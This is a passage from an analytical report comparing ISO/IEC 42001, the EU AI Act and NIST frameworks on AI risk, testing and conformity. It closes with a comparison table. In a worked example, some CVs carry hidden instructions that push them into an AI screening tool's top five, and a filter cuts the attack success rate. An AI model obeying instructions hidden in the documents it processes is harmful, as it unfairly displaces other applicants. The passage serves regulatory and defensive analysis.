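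ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act differ mainly in how they treat risk. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be positive or negative, and the organisation looks for risks and opportunities that affect its management system's goals. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 9 requires the provider to look for risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

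The two approaches can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose employers run 600,000 CVs a year through the CV tool, and 6,000 of them contain hidden instructions. Without the filter, 8% of these attacks succeed, so 480 manipulated CVs reach a top five. The filter cuts the rate to 1.2% and the number to 72. It costs €30,000 a year to maintain, and the company estimates a 50% chance of losing a €20,000 contract over the problem.

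If the company considers only its own finances, it may accept the risk, because avoiding an expected loss of €10,000 would cost €30,000. But about 400 more applicants a year could lose a place on a shortlist. Article 9(5) of the Act requires the company to reduce that risk as far as is technically feasible through design and development, and a working filter is plainly feasible.

Under 42001, an organisation must also assess the effects of its AI systems on individuals, groups and society, so the maker of the CV tool would have to identify the harm to applicants. ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 defines risk much as the Act does, by the probability and severity of a negative event. However, under 42001 the maker would apply its own criteria for which risks are acceptable, and no authority could overrule it. This freedom seems a better reason for a separate European standard than the definition of risk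 alone.

ISO/IEC 27090, the security standard, similarly addresses threats that concern the owner of an AI system more than its users or third parties, as IsecT observes. A provider that ranked these threats by the harm to itself could easily put model theft above hidden text, which is the wrong order for Article 15.

### The cost of separate standards

Separate European standards create extra work for companies that sell worldwide. A company of ten people that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must now compare its procedures with EN 18286, fill the gaps and keep both sets up to date. Its EU customers may ask for both standards, even if those in Japan or Canada never ask about EN 18286. The extra work costs a small company proportionally more than a large one, and uses some money that could have gone to better red teaming.

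Trade rules also favour international standards. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, members should base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. The dispute is therefore about whether 42001 is inappropriate for protecting people's health, safety and rights, or only incomplete, in which case a short European supplement might have been enough.

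Writing a new standard also took time. The first draft of EN 18286 failed its public enquiry in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. CEN and CENELEC approved the final version about two and a half years after ISO published 42001, and providers had no harmonised standard in the meantime.

The overlap reduces the burden somewhat. CEN's draft standard, *prEN 18286*, includes an annex that matches its clauses to those of 42001, so a company already certified to 42001 need not start again. NIST has published a similar comparison between its AI Risk Management Framework and 42001. This matches the framework's outcome on enabling AI testing, for example, to ISO's guidance on verification, monitoring and documentation.

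The case for separate standards is strongest for decisions about which risks are acceptable, because a company should not decide alone how much harm other people must bear. The case is much weaker for test methods, because counting how many of 300 attacks succeed works the same way everywhere, regardless of who bears the risk.

European practice partly reflects this difference. ISO and IEC developed 24029-2 with JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. An ISO-led standard on logging may also support Article 12 of the Act if the Commission approves it. For cybersecurity, though, JTC 21 is writing its own standard, prEN 18282. The provider of the CV tool can limit the duplication by running each test once, keeping the raw results and writing separate reports from them.

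### The AI Act, NIST and ISO/IEC compared

| | AI Act | NIST | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal force** | Binding law, with fines | Voluntary, unless a contract or another law requires it | Voluntary, unless a contract or another law requires it |
| **What is assessed** | The high-risk system and the provider's quality management | How an organisation manages AI risks, including measurements of its systems | The organisation under 42001, and the model or system under the test standards |
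| **Whose risk counts** | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights the system may harm | People, organisations and society, though the security profile stresses risk to the organisation | Mainly the organisation, with a separate assessment of effects on people and society |
| **Who sets thresholds** | The provider, before testing, and an authority can reject them | The organisation, according to its own risk tolerance | The organisation, and the draft of 24029-3 requires it to do so before testing |
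| **Is adversarial testing named?** | Not for high-risk systems, only for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Yes, as red-teaming in the profile for generative AI | Yes, in the draft of 24029-3 and in the planned parts of 42119 on red-teaming and generative AI |
| **What triggers a retest** | The provider's own schedule, and a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment | Regular testing during operation, and security checks after changes under SP 800-53 | Periodic repetition under 42119-2, and re-evaluation or new operating data under the draft of 24029-3 |
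| **Who checks** | The provider for most Annex III systems, a notified body for some systems, and market surveillance authorities after release | Reviewers whom the organisation chooses, and customers if their contracts allow it | Internal auditors and, if the organisation wants a 42001 certificate, an outside certification body |
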